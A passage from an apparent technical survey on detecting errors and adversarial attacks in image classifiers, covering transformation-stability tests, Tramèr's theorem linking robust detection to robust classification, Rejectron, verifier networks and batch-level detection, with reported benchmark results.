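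The guaranteed bound on the error rate can fail when future images don't come from the same source as the labelled ones. Suppose that 90% of accepted images are clear, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are foggy, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 4.8%, within a 5% target. If the foggy share later rises to half, the overall rate becomes 16%, even though the network and the threshold haven't changed.

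Jaeger and colleagues used Geifman and El-Yaniv's method on CIFAR-100 to set a threshold for a maximum error rate of 15%. The guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail when they corrupted the images. The ranking can deteriorate too. Rabanser and Papernot found that, as corruption of CIFAR-10 images became more severe, the risk-coverage curve moved further from that of a perfect ranking. The same happened when a network for detecting cancer received images from a different hospital. Raising the threshold therefore may not fully restore the original error rate.

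If the mix of images changes in a known way, reweighting can restore the guarantee, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains. In the fog example, if foggy images rise from 10% to 50% of the total, each labelled foggy image should count five times as much as before. This works only if the labelled set includes foggy images and the error rate in fog stays the same. An operator could instead set a separate threshold for fog, but would need enough labelled foggy images to support a separate guarantee. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% takes about 60 accepted images from each condition, even if none of them is misclassified.

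## Experiments that test whether a prediction survives small image changes

Running a network again on a slightly changed image may expose an error that confidence and feature checks miss. If the network labels a photograph "cat" and its mirror image "dog", at least one answer is wrong. Bahat and colleagues built an error detector on this idea, expecting right answers to stay stable and wrong ones to fluctuate under changes an ordinary camera might produce, such as a mirror flip or a slight zoom. They used the same test for natural and adversarial errors. The test works with any trained classifier because it needs only the images and the network's outputs.

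Networks with more stable predictions tend to be more accurate. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) reports a correlation above 0.84 between a network's accuracy and its stability under rotation. An error detector has a harder task because it must distinguish a single network's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Comparing an image with its mirror image

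Let F_c(x) be the probability that the network gives class c for image x, and let t(x) be the flipped copy. Bahat and colleagues measured the difference between the two outputs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ F_c(x) · ln( F_c(x) / F_c(t(x)) ),

where the sum runs over all classes. D is 0 if the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. The detector rejects the prediction if D exceeds a threshold.

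Suppose a network gives two photographs the same probabilities: 0.90 for cat, 0.07 for dog and 0.03 for fox. For the mirror image of one photograph it gives 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, so

D = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.88) + 0.07 · ln(0.07/0.08) + 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.04) ≈ 0.002.

For the mirror image of the other it gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, so

D = 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.07 · ln(0.07/0.60) + 0.03 · ln(0.03/0.10) ≈ 0.80.

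A threshold of 0.1 accepts the stable prediction and rejects the unstable one, although both have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.90.

The test can still be useful for networks trained on mirrored copies of their images, as many are. Such training pushes the output for each copy towards the true label, but it doesn't require the two outputs to match. Bahat and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without mirrored copies and found no meaningful difference in how well they could reject errors.

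### Results on attacked and ordinary images

Against attackers who didn't know about the detector, the flip test reached an AUROC of 0.966 on ImageNet in a top-5 setting, and 0.936 and 0.976 on two CIFAR-10 networks. Zooming in by 5% worked almost as well as flipping. When attackers aimed for more confident wrong answers on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of MSP fell to about 0.5 or below, while the flip test still detected the attacks well.

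Natural errors were harder to detect. The table gives the AUROC for each method. STL-10 is a set of colour photographs in ten classes, and "fine-tuned" means the classifier had some additional adversarial training.

| Images and classifier | MSP | Divergence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, fine-tuned | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
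| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.869 |

The trained detector is a small neural network. It receives the largest logits for the original image and for several altered copies, and learns from labelled examples which patterns in these logits go with errors. Bahat and colleagues recommend it only for natural errors, because an attacker could fool the detector as well as the classifier.

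Only part of the detector's advantage over MSP comes from the altered copies. In an earlier version of the work, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) also trained a detector on the original image's logits alone. On ImageNet it scored 0.866, and adding the copies raised this by only 0.009, so most of the improvement over MSP came from making better use of logits that the network had already computed. On STL-10, adding the copies raised the score from 0.814 to 0.846, which was most of the gain.

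### Attackers who know about the flip

Bahat and colleagues also tested attackers who knew both the classifier and the detector and wanted a particular wrong label. They set the threshold so that the detector falsely flagged 1% of images. The table shows how many attacks got past the detector and how much those attacks changed the image, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Attacker and detector | Attacks that got past | Average change | Largest change to a pixel |
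|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector, flip | 2% | 0.75 | 12 |
| Informed, flip | 100% | 1.64 | 18 |
| Informed, flip with sharpened probabilities | 53% | 7.54 | 51 |
| Informed, zoom with sharpened probabilities | 55% | 6.84 | 48 |
| Informed, small shift with sharpened probabilities | 84% | 4.17 | 32 |

An informed attacker could defeat the plain flip test every time with changes too small to notice. Dividing the logits by 0.12 before the softmax sharpens the probabilities, so the comparison depends mainly on the few leading classes. With this change, about half of the attacks failed, and the successful ones left visible marks. These results come from 250 images and one kind of attack. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the changes needed averaged 1.4 and were again hard to see.

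### When a label can flip

Each extra copy costs another run of the network, so it has to reveal something that the first run did not. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, approached this question through the logit margin, m, which is the gap between the two largest logits. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image changes, and let ‖Δ‖ be its Euclidean length. They proved that the label can flip only if

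m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

To see why, suppose that the label flips from class a to class b. On the original image, a led b by at least m. On the altered image, b has caught up or gone ahead, so it must have gained at least m on a:

m ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a.

For any two numbers,

(Δ_b − Δ_a)² = 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) − (Δ_a + Δ_b)² ≤ 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²).

The sum Δ_a² + Δ_b² is at most ‖Δ‖², because ‖Δ‖² also includes the squared changes in all the other logits. Hence m² ≤ 2‖Δ‖², and taking square roots gives m ≤ √2‖Δ‖. The constant √2 cannot be made smaller, because if m is 1, lowering a by 0.5 and raising b by 0.5 produces a tie with a change of length exactly 1/√2.

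An earlier, related inequality appears in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), which uses an upper limit L on how much the network can magnify a change in its pixels. If the margin m is greater than √2 · L · ε, no change of length ε can flip the label. For ordinary networks, the known limits are too loose to be useful. With the limit of 790,000 that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet, a margin of 10 guarantees the label only against changes shorter than about 0.00001. Kalita and Singh avoid this problem by measuring how far the logits move instead of relying on an upper limit.

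Suppose one prediction has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and another has logits of 6, 1 and 0. Their margins are 1 and 5, so the logits must move a Euclidean distance of at least 0.71 to flip the first prediction and 3.54 to flip the second. If a slight blur moves them by 1, only the first can flip. But MSP already ranks the first as more doubtful, at 0.67 compared with 0.99 for the second.

Stability can therefore add information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same logits respond differently to the image change. Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting images into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they tried to tell errors from correct predictions by the size of the logit change. The average AUROC was 0.515, close to guessing.

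The inequality also gives a guarantee of stability that takes little computation. For each of a set of unlabelled images, an engineer calculates √2 · ‖Δ‖ for the most disruptive of several slight changes, then sets a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below. A new image counts as stable if its margin is above the threshold. The chance that an image counts as stable and its prediction then flips is at most 5%, as long as new images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. In 84 tests, the highest rate was 0.3%. Overall, 23% of images counted as stable, but only 1.2% did for CNNs on CIFAR-10. The network was right on 98.9% of the stable images and 82.6% of the others, although the guarantee covers only flips, not accuracy.

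### Stability scores against confidence

Kalita and Singh then compared stability with MSP in 201 evaluations covering three sets of natural images and one of retinal scans. They altered each image slightly in six ways: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their stability score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered copies that keep the original label, and 1 minus the average change in MSP.

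The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on clean images. "Frozen" networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only their new final layer was trained on the target images.

| Networks | Evaluations | MSP | Stability score | Share of copies with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CNNs | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| CNNs trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
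| Thirteen varied frozen networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Frozen CNNs with five final layers each | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The stability score had a lower average than MSP in every family. For frozen CNNs, it was lower by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Running the network on seven versions of each image took 8 to 15 times as long as running it once.

The share of unchanged labels was a worse score on its own, and adding it to a model that already used MSP and the logit margin raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, where an operator most needs help, the share of unchanged labels had an AUROC of 0.508. Making the six changes stronger made the stability score worse.

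Shin and Kim found a similar overlap between MSP and feature distance. Used alone, their feature-based detector gained 5.6 percentage points of AUROC when it compared an image with examples of the image's predicted class instead of with the whole training set. When they combined the detector with MSP, the gain was about 0.2 points.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The results on natural errors conflict less than the conclusions do. Bahat and colleagues' divergence outperformed MSP by 0.010 on ImageNet and 0.001 on CIFAR-100, but did worse than MSP on both fine-tuned classifiers. Their clear improvements came from the trained detector, which also takes the original logits as input.

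The remaining difference could have several causes. Bahat and colleagues compared the probabilities of all classes, while Kalita and Singh's score uses only the label and the top probability. None of the six slight changes is a mirror flip. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them easily confused, but the newer study used between four and ten. The type of network also matters, since the deficit was 0.057 for frozen CNNs and 0.016 for CNNs trained fully on CIFAR-10.

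The choice of score is probably not the whole explanation, because Kalita and Singh also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, and it didn't beat MSP there either. Neither study ran both scores on the same ImageNet network, so the cause of the small gain on ImageNet is unclear.

### Averaging the copies instead of comparing them

One way of using altered copies did beat confidence on clean images. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities for flipped and slightly shifted copies and used the average as the confidence score. This reached an AUROC of 0.939 on the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for MSP, but both methods scored 0.865 on the thirteen varied networks.

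Averaging the probabilities for the original image and its altered copy preserves how confident the network was at first and whether the copy made it more or less so, which a measure of change discards. Suppose a network with two classes gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the flipped copy raises this to 0.9, the divergence is 0.15. If the copy lowers it to 0.5, the divergence is only 0.08. Judged by divergence, the prediction that gained support is therefore the more doubtful one, while the averages, 0.8 and 0.6, rank the two more sensibly. A prediction that stays at 0.5 has a divergence of zero, although it is no better than chance.

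Bahat and Shakhnarovich, who also worked on the flip test, had already made this change in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020). They averaged the probability of the predicted class over the original image and its copies, and scored the resulting ranking from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (perfect). On ImageNet, averaging raised the score of a ResNeXt, a CNN, from 0.862 to 0.873. On photographs of house numbers, the score rose from 0.690 to 0.839, and the share of images the system could classify with a 1% error rate rose from 17% to 56%.

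The copies must still show the same thing as the original. A mirrored digit is often not a digit, and relying on the flipped copy alone cut the house-number score from 0.68 to 0.39. Averaging can also fail when the changes look harmless. It assumes the network's average prediction over the copies will be close to its prediction for the original, and *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on medical images.

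Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tried to predict which correctly classified photographs a network would get wrong after they were rephotographed from a screen or a printed page. For each of 44 classifiers, they scored each photograph by averaging the probability of the true class over 18 artificially corrupted copies. The table shows the share of failures they found by checking the lowest-scoring fifth of the images, when the new photographs were only mildly degraded.

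| Score | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| MSP on the clean image | 58% | 36% |
| Average over 18 shifts, flips and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Average over 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |

The average over corruptions also ranked failures better than the drop in confidence did, by 0.086 in AUROC for screens and 0.020 for prints. This use of copies can help a team choose which images to test in a new camera setup. It can't detect errors after deployment, because it starts from images the network is known to have classified correctly.

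### Noise, attacks and unfamiliar objects

Comparing predictions across copies of an image is most useful when something has distorted the original probabilities and changing the image partly undoes the distortion. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, Kalita and Singh's networks were badly overconfident, and the stability score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful single change, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label then changes, the noise had probably caused the original label. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) had used the same principle to detect attacks by comparing the network's outputs for an image and a simplified copy.

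The benefit did not carry over to new conditions. A rule that combined stability with confidence gained 0.13 on noisy images when trained on labelled examples of the same noise. The gain was 0.009 when the rule was trained only on clean images, and 0.002 when it was trained on blur, weather and digital corruptions. An operator whose camera is known to produce noisy pictures at night could collect labelled examples of them and use the combined rule only at night.

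Kalita and Singh attacked fourteen CIFAR-10 networks without designing the attacks to evade the detector. With a budget of 2/255 per pixel, the stability score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scored 0.37, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, because the networks were more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones. Kalita and Singh had predicted the stability score's advantage before running the experiment, and it appeared in all 42 runs at every budget.

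At a budget of 8/255, the stability score's AUROC fell to 0.73. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that larger attacks tend to manipulate patterns that other networks share, and that transforming the image seldom undoes such attacks. Measuring how far the network's inner features moved worked better than the stability score at every budget, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.94.

Kalita and Singh also tested four of the networks against informed attackers with a budget of 4/255. An attacker who ignored the detector changed 98% of the predictions. One who put some weight on keeping the new predictions stable changed 70%, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. With much more weight on stability, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of predictions changed. Like the sharpened flip test, this detector made the attacker's task harder, though a different attack might both change most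 predictions and evade the detector.

A network that withstands attacks isn't necessarily good at ranking its own errors. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), two of the existing training methods with the highest accuracy under attack produced networks that ranked errors on attacked images comparatively poorly.

The evidence is mixed for objects that belong to none of the network's classes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018) trained networks on eight of STL-10's ten classes and tested them on all ten. The trained detector's average AUROC rose from 0.716 to 0.762 when it also received the altered copies. Kalita and Singh's untrained stability score did slightly worse than MSP on images of unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100 (0.844 versus 0.853).

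### Wrong answers that stay the same

All of these tests miss an error that the network repeats on every copy, which can happen when the changes leave the misleading cue in place. If snow leads a network to label foxes "dog", a mirrored, slightly blurred or slightly rotated copy still shows the snow. The network gives nearly the same probabilities for each copy, so the divergence is close to zero and the average is as confident as the original prediction.

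Kalita and Singh found many stable errors on the retinal scans. A frozen ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the scans correctly, but kept its label on 91% of the altered copies. One cause was that the proportions of the four classes differed between the training and test images. Scans with drusen, which are deposits beneath the retina, made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images. The network classified 12% of the drusen scans correctly, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

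To check this explanation, they created the same mismatch in CIFAR-10. They removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the data used to train a network's final layer, then tested the network on equal numbers of every class. It recognised birds and cats only 9% of the time, yet its prediction stayed the same on 82% of the altered copies of those images.

Where the true shares of the classes are known, an engineer can correct for part of this without retraining. The correction adds

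ln( share in use / share in training )

to the logit of each class. For the retinal scans, this adds 1.1 to drusen and subtracts 0.6 from normal scans, which had made up 47% of the training images. A scan that the network had called normal by a margin of less than about 1.8 over drusen can therefore change to drusen. Across all the networks that Kalita and Singh corrected in this way, the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%.

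## Detecting attacks when the attacker knows the detector

Bahat and colleagues' flip test, with sharpened probabilities, stopped about half of the attackers who knew how it worked. Many early detectors failed once attackers took them into account, as Tramèr notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022). Theorists have since found some limits on what any detector can do against informed attackers, and some developers now test new detectors against such attackers.

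### What attack detectors look for

Besides low confidence and unstable predictions, attack detectors use three main kinds of evidence. One is unusual internal features, such as a large feature distance or an abrupt change in features between layers.

Such a detector depends on the network that produces the features. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) moved detectors between CNNs, for example from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-34 or a MobileNetV2, and tested them against informed attackers. Detectors reused without adaptation had an average AUROC of 0.30, so they tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. Adapting them to the new network raised the average to 0.877, versus 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch. But with a fixed threshold, the adapted detectors correctly classified images as clean or attacked only 70.8% of the time.

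A second kind of trace is a change in image statistics. An adversarial change leaves the object looking the same but can disturb texture or fine detail, where brightness varies quickly from one pixel to the next. A detector that measures these properties directly depends less on the classifier, so an operator can replace the classifier more easily. Other statistical detectors compare a group of incoming images with a group of clean ones.

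The third kind is a suspicious sequence of queries. An attacker without the network's weights may need thousands of nearly identical queries to find an image that fools it. A detector that stores past queries can flag this search before it succeeds, even if no single image looks unusual.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Rejecting an altered image looks easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. Let g be a classifier with a built-in detector, so that for any image it gives either a label or a rejection. Call g robust at distance ε on an image x with true label y if

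- g(x) = y, and
- for every image within distance ε of x, g either gives the label y or rejects.

The first condition rules out a detector that simply rejects everything. Tramèr's theorem is that any such g can serve to build an ordinary classifier f, with no reject option, that gives the right label for every image within ε/2 of x. The classifier treats an image z, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

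1. Run g on z. If g gives a label, return it.
2. If g rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that g accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose that g is robust at distance ε on x, and that the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If g accepts z, its label must be y, because z is well within ε of x. If g rejects z, the search in step 2 is bound to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of z and g accepts x. The search may instead find some other image, w. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

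d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So w is also within ε of x, where g either rejects an image or labels it y. Since g accepted w, it must have labeled w as y. The classifier f is therefore correct, and it doesn't need access to the image the attacker started from. f is robust at ε/2 on every image where g is robust at ε, and it is at least as accurate as g on clean images.

Suppose images are points on a line, with a fox at 0 and a dog at 10. The detector accepts points within 1 of either animal and rejects everything else, so it is robust at a distance of 8. If an attacker moves the fox to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only between 0 and 1, and answers "fox". If the attacker moves the fox to 5, the search from 1 to 9 finds one accepted point for each animal, and the classifier may answer "dog". The classifier's robustness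 is therefore guaranteed only up to half the detector's distance.

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise, have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". A receiver who gets 011 knows that something went wrong, because only 000 and 111 are valid. The code can detect up to two flipped digits but can correct only one. Choosing the nearest valid message would turn 011 into 111, which is wrong if the sender transmitted 000 and two digits flipped. In Tramèr's construction, the clean images correspond to the valid messages and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

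### The theorem in reverse, and its price

The theorem also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an image if any other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label, then every image within ε/2 of the altered image must have that same wrong label. This includes the image halfway between x and the altered image, which is also within ε/2 of x. That can't happen if the classifier is robust at ε/2 on x.

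The reverse construction gives a rough estimate of how much a reject option could improve robustness. In 2021 the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at a budget of 4/255. By the construction, there is then a detector that is robust on about 79% of images at 8/255, where the best classifiers of the time scored about 67%. This is a gain of 12 points, but the detector also rejects or misclassifies about a fifth of clean images.

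Neither construction is practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a search within 4/255 allows up to nine choices for each, so it could have to check up to 9³⁰⁷² images. A more efficient search would skip most of them, but no known method is both fast and certain to find an accepted image when the detector is a deep network.

Even if the construction that turns a detector into a classifier is slow, limits on robust classification still imply limits on robust detection. In the setting of the trade-off theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy against changes of 2η, however slow it is. A detector with 99% clean accuracy therefore can't be robust on more than 19% of inputs against changes of 4η.

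### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published results were plausible. If a published detector is robust at ε on 90% of images, then there is a slow classifier that is robust at ε/2 on 90% of them, and researchers know fairly well how robust classifiers can be.

For the check, Tramèr chose 14 detectors whose papers gave enough detail to calculate a lower limit on accuracy with rejection:

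accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + ordinary errors).

One CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 20% of clean images, and its classifier misclassified 5% of clean images. These error rates add up to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%. The attacks changed images by a Euclidean distance of up to 4. At half that distance, the best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%.

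Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any that existed. The table gives seven of the results. The budget limits either the change to each pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change.

| Images | Detector's budget | Accuracy implied at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | length 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | length 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
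| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel | at least 7% | 5% |

Tramèr describes the 12 as far beyond the state of the art. Most are, but three beat it by only 2, 4 and 7 percentage points. Since the formula adds errors that may overlap, the true margins could be larger.

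The developers did not claim a breakthrough in classification in any of the 14 papers. Either they had made one without noticing, or their detectors were less robust than reported. Tramèr thinks the second is far more likely, because most of them had tested their detectors only against attackers who ignored the detector. Later attacks did break several of the detectors. The strongest claims still imply more robustness than today's best CNN has on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is 75% at 8/255, while the fourth and fifth rows of the table imply about 80% at 10/255 and 13/255.

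Certified defences give a more reliable comparison, because no later attack can lower their certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When these limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%. In these cases, detection did seem to handle perturbations about twice as large, but no larger, at similar robust accuracy.

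### What the theorem leaves open

The argument from plausibility assumes that a slow robust classifier would be nearly as surprising as a fast one. Tramèr argues this because robustness seems to be limited by a shortage of data, not of computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and still do much worse on new ones. But this is a judgement about current methods. On some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is possible in principle but takes too much computation, and the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for those tasks.

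Newer theory accounts for limits on computing power. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence of size about S that withstands all attackers smaller than about √S, or an attack of size about S that fools all defenders smaller than about √S, or both. Size means the size of the circuit doing the computation, so if S is 10¹⁸, the opponents are smaller than about 10⁹. A defence counts as successful if it either answers most attacked inputs correctly or flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

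The theorem doesn't determine which group contains photographs, and its guarantees are loose. In one worked example, a defence may still get 54% of attacked inputs wrong, or flag them at a rate that differs by only 0.1 percentage points.

Tramèr's theorem does not cover natural errors. His definition counts the rejection of a clean image as a failure, even if the classifier would have labelled that image wrongly. Under Chow's rule, the same rejection could spare an operator an error. A detector can therefore be worth having for natural errors even if it adds nothing against attacks.

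The theorem also concerns the worst image within the budget, whether or not a real attacker could find it. An attacker without access to the weights who can submit only a few hundred images might never find it. A detector that watches sequences of queries exploits the attacker's limits. The theorem doesn't cover such a detector because it assumes that the detector judges each image separately.

Finally, the proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for adversarial patches doesn't. Suppose the size of a change is the area of the smallest single patch that covers it. Altering a small square in the top left corner of an image and then another in the bottom right makes two small changes. But a single patch that covers both has to cover nearly the whole image, so the combined change is much larger than the sum of the two. The existence of a patch-robust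 detector therefore doesn't necessarily imply that a patch-robust classifier exists.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test images

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) addresses a harder problem, in which the attacker can submit any image, however much it differs from an ordinary one. It reaches a more hopeful conclusion by showing that a classifier can still make few errors if it may reject images and sees the whole batch of test images, without labels, before deciding which to answer.

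Detection needs a batch of images because almost every classifier makes some error, and an attacker who finds one can submit the same image a thousand times. A rule that tests each image separately will accept every copy if it accepts the first. Testing the batch as a whole can reveal a dense cluster of images in a place where the training set has none.

The method, called Rejectron, is for tasks with two classes. It works with a fixed family of classifiers, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane in two, and a tolerance b:

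1. Choose a classifier h from the family that fits the training labels.
2. Look for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on every training image but disagrees with it on more than a share b of the test images, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every image on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining images with h.

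Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the family contains the true rule for labelling images. If h were wrong on more than a share b of the accepted test images, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those errors while agreeing with it on the training images. Step 2 would then have found the true rule, or another rule that disagrees with h at least as much, and the method would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share b of the test images, so there are fewer than 1/b rounds. The method never rejects a training image, so it seldom rejects new images of the same kind.

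With n training images and n test images, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

b = √( (2d/n) · log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. The method gives wrong answers on at most a share b of the test images, whatever the attacker does. It would also reject at most a share b of the unaltered test images.

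Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the share of the altered batch that the system rejects is at most b plus the share that the attacker replaced. If b is 2% and the attacker replaces 30% of the images, the system rejects at most 32% of the batch. They can't guarantee few rejections against every attack, because an attacker could replace every image with nonsense that the system ought to reject.

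The assumptions are demanding. The right label for a given image must not change between training and use, and the operator must be able to wait for a full batch, which is practical for a nightly scan for banned images but not for a self-driving car. If the best classifier in the family mislabels a share η of images, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

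The number of images required is another obstacle. For d = 10 and a million training images, b is about 2%. For d = 11 million, roughly the number of weights in a ResNet-18, the same guarantee would require more than 2 trillion training images and as many test images. A CNN may need far fewer in practice, but that doesn't follow from this theorem.

In small experiments with handwritten letters, a version of Goldwasser's method that ignores the training labels rejected mostly attacked images. When the training set had only lower-case letters, it rejected mostly capitals. But *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Goldwasser's method performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks.

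### Why the two results do not conflict

Tramèr's detector is a fixed rule that the attacker can study before choosing an image. His construction runs the detector on many neighbouring images, which works only if the rule stays the same for all of them. Rejectron chooses its rule only after the attacker has submitted the whole batch, and changing one image can change which others it rejects. Tramèr's construction therefore has no fixed detector to run on the neighbouring images.

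The two results also define an error differently. Tramèr compares the answer with the label of the original image, which makes sense if the attacker changes the image only slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues compare it with the true label of the image that the attacker submits. If someone replaces a photograph of a fox with a real photograph of a cat, "cat" is an error by the first definition and a correct answer by the second. Under the first definition, no system that accepts ordinary photographs could withstand unlimited changes, because an attacker could always make such a replacement.

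Palumbo and colleagues combined access to the unlabelled test images with rejection to defend against small changes. Their system rejects any image too close to the boundary between classes, much as in Tramèr's reverse construction. In theory, if a perfect classifier exists with a safety margin of 2ε around every image, a system with access to the test images can withstand attacks of size ε without rejection and 3ε with it. However, their theoretical method may fail to find a classifier that meets its conditions.

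A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best classifier the paper cites. The comparison favours the paper's system because rejecting an altered image always counts as a success. Adversarially trained CNNs have since reached 75% at the same limit without rejecting any images.

### A second network as a check

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left a ResNet-18 classifier unchanged and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to check its predictions. The verifier's training data included attacked images that fooled the classifier and were also chosen to be hard for the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's predicted class.

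They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean images and then tested the detector against attackers who knew how it worked. For comparison, they also attacked older detectors, each with an attack designed for it. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | False alarms with the verifier's own thresholds | Verifier, attack within 8/255 per pixel | MSP, attack within 8/255 per pixel | Verifier, attack within Euclidean length 3 |
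|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 38.8% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 41.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 62.0% |

The verifier did much better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) and three other older scores. Nearly all the improvement came from training on attacks aimed at the verifier. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, 53.8% of successful attacks got past the full verifier, and 99.8% got past a version without that training.

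The last column shows how narrow the protection is. The verifier was trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When attacks instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the verifier caught fewer of them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN than flagging images at random would have. STL-10 may be an exception because its images are larger, so a change of the same length is fainter at each pixel.

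Tramèr's check suggests that the main result is believable. The classifier was right on 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images, at least 96.4% of attacks on it succeeded, and 57.2% of those got past the verifier. Accuracy with rejection is therefore at most

0.93 × (1 − 0.964 × 0.572) ≈ 0.42.

This implies a classifier with 42% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% that researchers had reached by 2021. An operator who can retrain the classifier would therefore do better with adversarial training, at least on CIFAR-10, and the verifier makes more sense for someone who can't change the classifier.

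### Testing a batch instead of an image

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. It measures how widely the features spread within each group, and how each image's features vary under added random noise. To set the alarm threshold, it pools the two groups, splits the pool at random many times, and measures how large a difference arises by chance. A clean batch then triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time.

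They tested the method on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4/255. The table shows how often the method flagged a batch of attacked images. In each row, the informed attacker tried to evade the measure in that row.

| Measure | 10 images, attacker unaware | 10 images, informed attacker | 50 images, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
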